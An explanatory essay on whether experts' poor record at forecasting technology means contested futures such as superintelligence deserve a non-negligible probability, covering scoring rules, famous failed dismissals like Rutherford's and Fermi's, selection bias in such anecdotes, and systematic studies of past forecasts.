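# Poor forecasting records and the probability of contested technological futures

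## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which inventions people will manage to build, and by when. It has a poor reputation because some forecasters ruled out machines that appeared within a few years, and others set dates for machines that had still not been built when those dates came. Some writers argue that, since even experts so often misjudge technology, nobody is justified in confidently ruling out a contested future, meaning a possible development where informed people disagree about whether or when it will happen. They say everyone should instead give it what the debate calls a "finite probability". Other writers agree that the forecasts were wrong but reject this conclusion.

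The most debated technological future at present is the arrival of a machine more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Forecasts of when this will happen vary widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts has a median of 2047. That median is thirteen years earlier than the one from a survey taken a year before.

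In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) dismisses the prospect of superintelligence. He writes that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that if it is possible, many key innovations are still needed. He considers the idea that AI systems will design their own successors a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, so decades of unfulfilled promises count against the people who repeat it now.

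The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, is at the other end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They acknowledge that three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up AI progress as much as they now estimate it has. They continue to forecast, but infer from this miss that the model needs repair and that their dates should move earlier.

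The philosopher Toby Ord takes an agnostic position in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Experts have long disagreed, so many of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones. Ord argues that anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must assume that equally informed people almost never see the matter more clearly, whereas he thinks they do about half the time. His own median is 2038, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. The three differ partly because they do not mean quite the same machine, but they also respond differently to the knowledge that forecasts go wrong.

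### The terms

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in rain tomorrow would regard 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind have happened, and the *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate it. Suppose that 60 technologies were each predicted to arrive within a decade, and 12 did. The base rate is 20%. If 15 of the 60 had a working prototype at the time of the prediction, and 9 of those 15 arrived within the decade, the base rate for that narrower class is 60%. A new technology with a working prototype fits both classes. Both rates are correct, and the arithmetic does not settle which one to use.

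The choice of reference class matters in arguments about superintelligence. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. One commenter replies that any single decade, out of all possible decades, has a probability far below 1%. Chappell answers that the relevant class is decades that follow progress which surprised almost everyone, and in which a fair number of experts take the prospect seriously. Another participant supposes a 25% chance over the next hundred years, divides it evenly to get 2.5% per decade, and then cuts the figure fivefold for the coming decade, which leaves 0.5%.

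*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events and ten of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at 10%. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observes that anyone can look well calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads.

*Discrimination*, also called resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. For example, Anna, Ben and Carla each forecast a hundred possible inventions, of which twenty will appear. Anna gives every invention 20%. She is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because she gives the same probability to the inventions that will appear as to those that will not. Ben gives 80% to twenty inventions, of which sixteen appear, and 5% to the other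 eighty, of which four appear. He is as well calibrated as Anna, and his forecasts are far more useful. Carla gives 50% to the same twenty inventions Ben picked and 40% to the rest, so her discrimination is good but her calibration is bad.

None of this can be checked if a forecaster doesn't state probabilities. Muehlhauser notes that when half of someone's predictions come true, how well they did depends on whether they were 90% or 50% confident in each.

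### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Two rules are standard, and in the forms given here, lower scores are better for both.

The *Brier score* is the squared error. Write p for the stated probability, and let the outcome be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is (outcome − p)². A forecaster who gave 10% to something that happened gets (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. Had it not happened, the score would have been (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every figure.)

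The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually occurred. For a forecaster who gave an event a probability of 0.1, the score is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 if the event happened and −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 if it did not.

| Probability stated | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.000 | 11.51 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
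| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.810 | 2.30 |

The two rules penalize mistaken extreme confidence very differently. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it 0.001% have Brier scores that differ by only 0.02, but their logarithmic scores are 4.61 and 11.51. A forecaster who called the event impossible, giving it a probability of zero, gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

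Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score, if a forecaster's credence is c and the stated probability is p, the expected score is c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − c), which is negative when p is below c and positive when p is above c, so the expected score is lowest when p equals c.

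A Brier score averaged over many forecasts reflects both calibration and discrimination. Anna's average is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.07. Carla's is 0.186, worse than Anna's, although Carla can tell likely inventions from unlikely ones and Anna cannot.

A single outcome is weak evidence about who forecasts well, even though different forecasts get different scores. One critic in the discussion of Chappell's argument complains that a 2% chance of superintelligence within a decade is unfalsifiable, because if superintelligence doesn't arrive, people who said 0.002%, 2% or even 60% can all still think they were right. In that case, the 2% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.0004 and the 60% forecast would have a score of 0.36.

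### What "assign it a finite probability" can mean

Taken literally, the phrase doesn't restrict what the probability can be, since every probability is finite, including zero. In practice, people use it to express at least three different conclusions.

The weakest conclusion is that the probability is *above zero*. It requires only the premise that people who exclude the contested future might be mistaken, which hardly anyone denies, even among those who dismiss that future. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, for example, a critic dismisses human-level AI by the end of 2032 but still gives it a nonzero probability, perhaps less than 1 in 10,000. The critic adds that the only temptation to go higher comes from a wish to herd with other forecasters.

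More often the speaker means that the probability is *large enough to affect a decision*, which depends on what is at stake. In standard expected-value terms, a precaution is worth its cost C when the probability p times the loss L that it would prevent is greater than C. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, the threshold is 0.1%, so a credence of 1% justifies the precaution and a credence of 1 in 10,000 does not. If the loss is $1 trillion, the threshold falls to one in a million, and the critic's 1 in 10,000 is more than enough. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, an earlier essay on global catastrophes, Chappell suggests that society might reasonably ignore the danger below about one in a million, and treats anything from roughly 0.1% to 5% for this century as a modest estimate, while calling the numbers basically made up.

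To reach this conclusion, the argument needs the premise that dismissers are wrong often enough about claims of this kind for the chance of error to exceed the threshold, not just that they can be wrong. Someone who dismisses AI risk may think its probability is negligible, or may think it is acceptable to ignore the risk even though its probability is not negligible. These views are easy to confuse, and Chappell says that when he disagrees with philosophers who dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear which one they hold.

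The strongest conclusion is that one should *spread credence widely over the outcomes*. Suppose two people both give 10% to the arrival of some machine within ten years. The first gives the remaining 90% to its never arriving. The second gives 10% to each of the ten decades in the coming century. Both think the next decade matters, but only the second has spread credence widely. A participant in the discussion of *Failures in technology forecasting* applies this distinction to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who gave 10% to a nuclear chain reaction. The participant argues that the important question is how much uncertainty there was in the whole distribution, and that whether 10% counts as negligible is irrelevant.

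Spreading probability widely across outcomes requires assuming that nothing anybody knows, whether from a trend, a model or an expert's judgement, favours some outcomes much over others. This is a much stronger claim than that forecasters are often wrong. Ben got four of his twenty picks wrong, and it would be odd to conclude that his list was worthless.

### Dismissals and false alarms

The claim that "forecasts often fail" conflates two kinds of mistake. A *dismissal* is a forecast that a technology is impossible or too distant to matter, and it fails when the technology arrives. The famous examples are Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy and Wilbur Wright's dismissal of flight. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recalls a more recent one. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of good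 predictions, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. The forecast's Brier score is about 0.95 and its logarithmic score about 3.77.

A *false alarm* is a forecast of a technology that did not arrive by the predicted date. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, includes several about machine intelligence. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. That year, I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent" machine by the end of the century. In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

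A history of mistaken dismissals supports people who expect a technology, while a history of false alarms supports those who doubt it. Say your credence in an invention is 10%, and it drops to 1% when an expert tells you the invention is impossible. If you then learn that experts of this sort have a history of mistaken dismissals, you have reason to trust the verdict less, and your credence moves back up towards 10%. If instead an enthusiast promises the invention within ten years and your credence rises to 60%, learning that such enthusiasts have a history of false alarms brings it back down. The claim that forecasters are often wrong supports neither side unless we also know which kind of mistake they made and how often.

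The same people can make both mistakes. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, so the scenario had erred toward a false alarm. By November their group had erred in the other direction, because its models had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that occurred.

### The two sides, premise by premise

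The argument from poor forecasting runs as follows, with each conclusion placed after the premises that it needs.

1. People who knew their field well have often been wrong about which technologies would arrive, and when.
2. The people who now dismiss a contested future are in no better position than those who were wrong before, so the old rate of error applies to them too.
3. Whoever learns that a forecaster belongs to a group with a high rate of error should rely less on that forecaster's verdict. *Therefore the contested future deserves a probability above zero.*
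4. Confident dismissals fail often enough that, after this correction, the probability passes the level at which it affects decisions. *Therefore the contested future deserves a probability large enough to act on.*
5. No trend, model or argument separates the possible outcomes well enough to justify concentrating belief on a few of them. *Therefore credence should be spread widely.*

Those who hold the counter-view can grant the first premise and answer with these:

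1. A list of mistaken dismissals leaves out the dismissals that proved right, so it does not yield a rate of error.
2. The record also contains false alarms. They weaken the testimony of people who expect the contested future, so the fact of frequent error does not by itself raise its probability.
3. A forecaster with a poor record may still give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Predictability is a matter of degree, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, puts it.
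4. An even spread of credence depends on how one divides up the outcomes, and ignorance supplies no reason to prefer one division to another.
5. Extraordinary developments are rare, so a claim that one is near starts from a low base rate and needs strong evidence. Williams makes this the default for a sceptic, while granting that the people who expect superintelligence soon might be right.
6. *Therefore credence in a contested future should follow the evidence about that future, and where the evidence is poor enough the right number may be very low.*

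Both lists presuppose that some credence is appropriate. Some people reject this because they think the uncertainty is *radical*, or Knightian, meaning too deep for any single probability. A related position is that planners can manage without forecasts. Bostrom quotes Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who write about nanotechnology that preparing for the future requires knowledge, attention to the present and resilient institutions, but not accurate prediction.

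## Famous dismissals that turned out wrong

The best-known expression of distrust in expert dismissals is the First Law of the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, from *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Clarke wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls something impossible. His example was Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy. As a claim about error rates, the law is exaggerated, since elderly physicists have long been right to reject perpetual motion machines.

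Toby Ord draws a much narrower conclusion from some of the same history in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to human survival. *Failures in technology forecasting*, Michael Aird's reply from the same year, quotes the passage. Ord accepts that when eminent scientists confidently rule out a technology, their view is a reason to be sceptical of it. He says only that the scientists' record is not good enough for anyone "to bet our lives against it". An expert's dismissal may therefore lower the probability of a technology, but not so far that people can ignore a danger to everyone.

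In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that key technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the people who will build them. He grants that "fifty years" is sometimes correct, but says that people who give that answer usually mean they don't see how to do it, and that this feels the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two. If he is right, an expert's "fifty years" does little to show whether a technology is near or distant. Outsiders are even worse placed to judge the date, because it depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most people rely on what they know themselves.

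Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs had recently scored 50 to 60% on these, and within months one reached about 70%. Yudkowsky concludes that the panel's confidence wasn't based on a model of progress. One panel's hesitation is weak evidence for that, but the question was a fair test, because anyone who can rule out a feat for decades should be able to name easier feats to rule out for two years.

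Ord and Yudkowsky both rely on the examples of Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and Wilbur Wright. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the essayist Scott Alexander have used the same examples, so the evidence for each is worth checking.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces two reports of the talk. According to the London *Times*, Rutherford was discussing what happens when protons strike atoms. He said that single collisions might release far more energy than the proton supplied, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way, and that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Four days later, *Nature*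 reported the "moonshine" remark in a sentence that did not mention protons.

He was right about protons. A nucleus repels them, so nearly all miss and the energy spent accelerating them is wasted. Backreaction compares the scheme to fueling an engine with antimatter made at CERN, and describes the remark as perfectly reasonable in context.

This defence doesn't cover everything Rutherford said. The editors of Leo Szilard's memoirs quote a 1939 biography in which Rutherford says more broadly that people cannot control atomic energy to any commercially valuable extent and are "not likely ever" to do so. That forecast covered any method of controlling atomic energy, and it was wrong.

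Rutherford may have been less dismissive in private. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he knew by the 1930s that a plentiful supply of neutrons would release atomic energy quickly and on a large scale, but he knew of no such supply. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. Ord mentions this theory in a footnote and says that, if true, it would still show that the public assertions of leading authorities cannot be trusted. Aird thinks the lesson would then apply mainly where experts have a motive to hide what they believe.

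Ord writes that Szilard had the idea of the nuclear chain reaction "the very next morning". Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, gives no date. He read Rutherford's words in the newspapers and thought about them while walking around London. As he crossed Southampton Row, it occurred to him that an element which released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, if there was enough of it in one place. Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history*, dates this to 12 September, the day of the *Times* report. BBC's *A Point of View* dates it to early October.

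Szilard had the principle of a chain reaction but didn't know of any element that would sustain one. He suspected beryllium, because an incorrect published figure for the mass of helium made it look unstable. He wanted to test all 92 elements, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the £2,000 this would cost. On 21 December 1938, after experiments on indium had also led nowhere, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction because he couldn't make it work. Otto Hahn's paper on the splitting of uranium came out about two weeks later. Lists of failed dismissals don't mention that Szilard, who is famous for refuting Rutherford, had himself given up on the idea just before it turned out to be right.

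### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard learned of fission in January 1939. He thought that splitting uranium probably released neutrons, which could split more uranium, and he wanted physicists to keep quiet about it. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell Fermi so. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons and then of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. He said that if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia, he would get excited.

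The story that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", meaning 10%, comes from Szilard, who had disagreed with him and turned out to be right. Szilard recorded it on tape around 1960, after Fermi's death. Ord gives the words in his main text and the number in a footnote. Yudkowsky restates the number as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. He also believes Fermi later said that net power from fission was fifty years away, but he admits that he didn't keep the citation, so that quotation shouldn't count for much.

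Aird points out that Fermi's estimate of 10% may not have been a mistake. Fermi may have been well calibrated, and this may have been the one time in ten that a 10% event happens. We would need a fair sample of his other forecasts to find out. The wording clearly failed, since most people would take "remote possibility" to mean much less than 10%. One commenter replies that this is as bad for the listener as a mistaken estimate, because if experts who privately believe 10% say "remote" in public, nobody can learn from them whether a technology is close. Aird answers that one can ask for a number, as Rabi did.

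Fermi acted more like someone who gave a chain reaction a 10% chance than someone who dismissed it. He had thought of the chain reaction independently, discussed it at a meeting in Washington, and set up an experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw them on 3 March, and Fermi saw them too after borrowing their neutron source. He was running the first reactor by December 1942. Szilard recalls that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Rabi similarly objected that a 10% chance called for action, not that the figure was too low.

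The story has also changed in retelling. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says Fermi lost the argument over whether to publish. In Szilard's account, Fermi first gave way to the majority but insisted on publishing after a French team did, and the Columbia results appeared that April.

### Wright's fifty years, and the surprise of Hiroshima

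Wilbur Wright's forecast is the least well documented. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Ord quotes the speech in a footnote, and neither he nor Yudkowsky cites anything from 1901.

Aird suggests three other explanations. Wright may have invented the remark to make the achievement sound more impressive, or his memory of it may have become exaggerated over seven years. Or he may have said it in frustration and not meant it as a forecast. The last explanation seems the most natural, because the brothers built a wind tunnel that same autumn, which would be odd if he expected to wait until 1951. Even if he meant it, he said it once and in private, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts choose to publish.

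Other people had ruled out flight in public, and Ord refers to a "staggering list" of eminent scientists who did, but he names none of them. Yudkowsky links to a list without sources, and when Aird looked up its first and last quotations, he could substantiate only the first. Some people did expect somebody to build an aeroplane. A journal called *Flying* started in January 1901, and the University of Houston's radio series on engineering describes the inventor Samuel Langley as everybody's favourite at the time to build the first one, though he didn't succeed.

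The fourth case appears only in Yudkowsky's essay. He says that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the Hiroshima headlines, and that a physicist outside the project probably still thought they were fifty years away when the first reactor was already running. Aird agrees that very few people knew. Harry Truman learned of the bomb only on becoming President, and most of the people working on it didn't know what it was for. But most technologies are not developed in secret wartime projects, and Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had programmes of their own. Aird also knows of no evidence about what uninformed people expected. The historian Wellerstein (2014) writes in *Death dust, 1941* that one of the biggest misconceptions about the project is that nobody outside classified circles had thought of nuclear weapons before Hiroshima. The public's ignorance of the bomb doesn't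 show that people had believed it impossible.

### How anyone can find four blunders

Aird argues that even if all four cases were as clear as the retellings make them, they would be weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, because nobody picked them at random. Ord and Yudkowsky either looked for failures or remembered the ones that suited their point.

To illustrate his argument, suppose experts have made 10,000 confident dismissals, and one in ten of the mistaken ones is striking enough for people to retell. A writer searches the whole record for four striking blunders. The table compares this writer with someone who draws four dismissals at random, all of which turn out to be wrong.

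| How often dismissals are wrong | Mistaken dismissals | Striking ones, on average | Chance that the record holds at least four striking ones | Chance that four random ones are all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.1 | about 4 in a million | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 99% | 1 in 100 million |
| 99% | 9,900 | 990 | nearly 100% | 96% |

A writer looking for dismissals that turned out wrong will almost certainly find them whether experts are wrong 1% or 99% of the time. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other, is therefore about 1.01. Someone who initially thought the two error rates equally likely would raise their probability for the higher one from 50% to 50.3%. If four dismissals drawn at random had all turned out wrong, the ratio would be about 96 million.

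The first row assumes that experts are wrong only once in 10,000 dismissals. Four striking blunders would then be very hard to find, so finding them refutes the view that an expert's "impossible" is practically certain. Aird similarly says that these cases would not change his mind much unless he had started out believing that experts are almost certainly right, and he admits that many people may start with that belief.

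Aird also notices that writers keep returning to the same stories, such as those of Rutherford and Fermi. He thinks this is probably because they read each other. It could also mean that clear cases are scarce, since one might expect different writers to find different examples if the record held 990 striking blunders.

*Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on forecasting, recommends that people who are too confident in negative predictions read lists of failed ones, and links to six. Reading them may make people humbler, but however many examples the lists contain, they can't show how often negative predictions fail, because they include only failures.

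### The replies to Aird

Aird first suggested that the Rutherford case was less surprising than it looks, because the dismissal helped cause its own refutation. Ord writes in a footnote that Rutherford's pessimism grated on Szilard and prompted him to look for a way to prove it wrong. One commenter replied that this makes things worse for forecasters. The commenter argued first that Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his remark would provoke a discovery, so the episode shows how unpredictable technology is. The second argument was that if dismissals regularly provoked people into disproving them, the most confidently dismissed dangers would be the most likely to arrive. Aird largely conceded the first point. On the second, he expects that the effect exists but that ordinary error and a weak tendency towards accuracy mostly outweigh it.

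Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, gave a different reply, arguing that even hand-picked cases are informative if the set they come from is small. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important advances surprised nearly everyone. Kokotajlo thinks both might be in the top 20, in which case at least 10% of the top 20 did.

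This is a good answer to anyone who expects a clear warning before every major technology. But it doesn't give the error rate of dismissals, because Kokotajlo starts from the technologies that arrived, and measuring that rate requires starting from the ones that experts dismissed. Two arrivals would mean a 20% error rate if experts had dismissed ten major technologies, but 0.2% if they had dismissed a thousand. The same list of 100 advances is consistent with both. The floor also depends on the surprise being real, and wartime secrecy accounts for much of the surprise at nuclear weapons.

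Another commenter defended small samples with an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. Someone who has no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a great deal from weighing one. Aird accepts this but is mainly worried about how the sample was chosen. Hubbard's jelly baby was picked at random. If a friend had searched for the heaviest one, its weight would show how heavy a jelly baby can get but reveal little about the average. Similarly, the famous cases show how badly an expert can miss, and they should impress anyone who had assumed that experts miss by about 20%.

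A commenter objected that Aird has too many ways to excuse a failed prediction. He can set aside Rutherford because he may have been hiding his views, Fermi because he expressed himself badly, and Wright because the source is poor. The commenter doubts that these flaws are any worse than those of the average twentieth-century prediction. If the commenter is right, today's experts will have similar excuses when they turn out to be wrong, which won't help anyone who relies on their predictions now. Aird said that the comment had improved his thinking. A fair count would also have to exclude successful dismissals that were insincere, vague or badly sourced.

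### Why dismissals might fail in the same way

The writer Gwern Branwen offers an explanation in *Technology Forecasting* for why experts would be prone to dismiss too much. A technology fails only if every way of building it fails, but critics tend to look at one design, find a step in it that won't work, and conclude that nobody will reach the goal.

If there are five independent ways to build something, each with a 20% chance of working, a critic who examines any one of them will correctly expect it to fail. But the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one works is about 67%.

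Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy in the *Times* was right about protons, but the energy came by way of neutrons. According to the New York Review of Books, Szilard objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. *Technology Forecasting* observes that a critic could have correctly told the Wrights that their methods would never lead to flight like a bird's, and that it wouldn't have mattered. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing bomb material in parallel because its leaders could not tell which would work.

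A related mistake is to multiply the probabilities of steps that aren't all necessary. Gwern's example is cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. A sceptic might give 10% each to dying in a hospital, being frozen within hours, the storage company surviving and regrowing a healthy body, for a total probability of 0.01%. But people can die elsewhere and still be frozen in time, and they might stay frozen even if the company goes bankrupt. Yudkowsky criticises the same trick in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* (2013), saying that one can lower the apparent probability of almost anything by listing only the steps that must all go right.

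Some single-obstacle arguments are sound because a law of physics can rule out every route, as the laws of thermodynamics do for perpetual motion. Gwern says a valid disproof of cryonics would show that the brain loses the relevant information within minutes or hours of death. All the routes may also share a difficult step. If the five routes above all needed a part that had only a 10% chance of being possible, the chance of success would drop from 67% to 6.7%, and adding more routes could never raise it above 10%. It is therefore useful to ask critics whether their obstacle blocks one design or all of them.

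The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how often dismissals fail. It is also more useful for predicting whether a technology will arrive than when. Physicists have tried many designs for fusion power since the 1950s, but no commercial plant is running yet. Someone who counted the possible routes to fusion in 1960 and expected one to work by 1980 would have been wrong.

### Dismissals that were reasonable at the time

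In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky argues that Fermi had no physical reason to put the chance of a chain reaction as low as ten per cent. Nobody had demonstrated one, but nobody would have done so yet even if it were possible, and it would have taken some new fact of physics to make it impossible. He suspects that Fermi was playing the sober doubter and made the number up.

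Yudkowsky soon published a partial retraction, *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*. Readers had persuaded him that developing nuclear weapons may have required uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. It decays faster than ordinary uranium, so a much older Earth would have had too little of it. If nuclear weapons did depend on it, they were nearly impossible, and Fermi's ten per cent might have been fair, though Yudkowsky still can't see why it should be ten and not two or fifty. This supports the estimate more than Fermi's judgment, because when he gave it, physicists had not yet worked out that uranium-235 was the form that slow neutrons split.

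The If Anyone Builds It page returns to the harsher view of Fermi. It considers the defence that he might have reasoned from the fact that the Earth hasn't already blown up in a chain reaction. It replies that people can always find equally good arguments against things that are true, and that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature doesn't. This is a fair warning about excuses made up afterwards, but it judges the reasoning by the result. Even a sound estimate of 10% will look foolish in the one case in ten where the event happens.

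In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Yudkowsky asked readers for other cases where the sceptics had the better argument on the evidence of their day and were still wrong. His own example was Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Sun was around sixty million years old, which failed because nobody yet knew about nuclear energy. One reader suggested continental drift, which geologists resisted when it had no workable mechanism. Neither example is really about technology. A better candidate was graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. According to theory, such crystals were unstable, but in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated one. Another reader replied that the theory was right about a free-standing sheet, which tends to scroll up, and that the pessimists had forgotten that the sheet could be put on a backing. If so, this is another case of ruling out a goal because one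 way of reaching it would not work.

One dismissal found in the search may also never have happened. A reader listed Mortimer Taube, an information scientist who wrote in 1960 that machines could not play chess. Another reader looked up the context and found that Taube thought playing chess involved having something like a human player's experience, and had not denied that a machine could choose good moves. The first reader then marked the example as apparently wrong.

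Showing that a dismissal was reasonable may make expert dismissals look less reliable. A careful sceptic today can claim to be different from Rutherford if he was careless, but if he reasoned well and was wrong because nobody had yet discovered fission, then careful reasoning is not enough protection. In *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, the philosopher Roush objects to a similar inference about scientific theories because one must first show that our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own. That objection is good where their mistakes came from methods we have since improved, but weaker where they came from a missing fact, because experts with better methods still don't know which facts they are missing.

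## What systematic counts of past technology forecasts show

To measure how often forecasters are wrong, several researchers have listed the forecasts in an old book or set of reports and graded each one against what happened. This avoids the main fault of the famous stories, because it counts successes as well as failures. The share of correct forecasts in the main studies ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to count and how strictly they graded it.

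### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the eight panellists worked independently. They gave a 1 to a truly remarkable prediction and a 2 to a good one, if it had come true, a 3 to one that might still happen, a 4 to one that was wrong, and a 5 to one that made them wonder what the authors had been thinking. A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45 of the hundred passed. The rule is demanding, since a forecast failed if four panellists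 gave it a 2 and the other four gave it a 3.

Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes got the best grades. Forecasts of human hibernation for months or years and of mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, and no other field did better than 50%. The overall 45% therefore combines one field where forecasting worked with eight where it worked much less well. Albright suggests that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, may have made computing easier to predict.

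### Military technology, and the trouble with dates

The highest figure comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two officials of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about warfare around 2020, from sources that included a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by an army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided", and asked ten senior army scientists to grade their accuracy from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The average was 0.76. Technologies for gathering and handling information scored 0.87, and weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65, which resembles the pattern Albright found.

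Kott and Perconti graded the forecasts generously by counting a technology as available if any developed country had a tested prototype, offered it for sale or had put it into experimental use, even if no army had adopted it widely. But they also made the grading harsher by deleting the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be available if research on Z goes well" became "X will be available."

They also give a figure of 89%, reached by counting as correct every statement that pointed to a research area where people have made significant advances and still invest. This standard is too lenient to be useful, because a 1960 forecast of commercial fusion power by 1980 would count as correct.

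Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a much lower one from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which scored about 300 forecasts. About 38% of those that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those that looked further. To succeed, a forecast had to predict an event that happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. If the event came in 1995, the forecast failed, even though the forecaster had been too cautious.

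Some of the 86% of long-range forecasts that failed predicted events that did happen, but at a different time. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time required as often as they underestimated it. They concluded that expert judgement is best for predicting whether something will happen, because it produced the most forecasts of events that eventually did, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. A contested future usually raises both questions, and a poor record on dates need not mean an equally poor record on whether events will happen at all.

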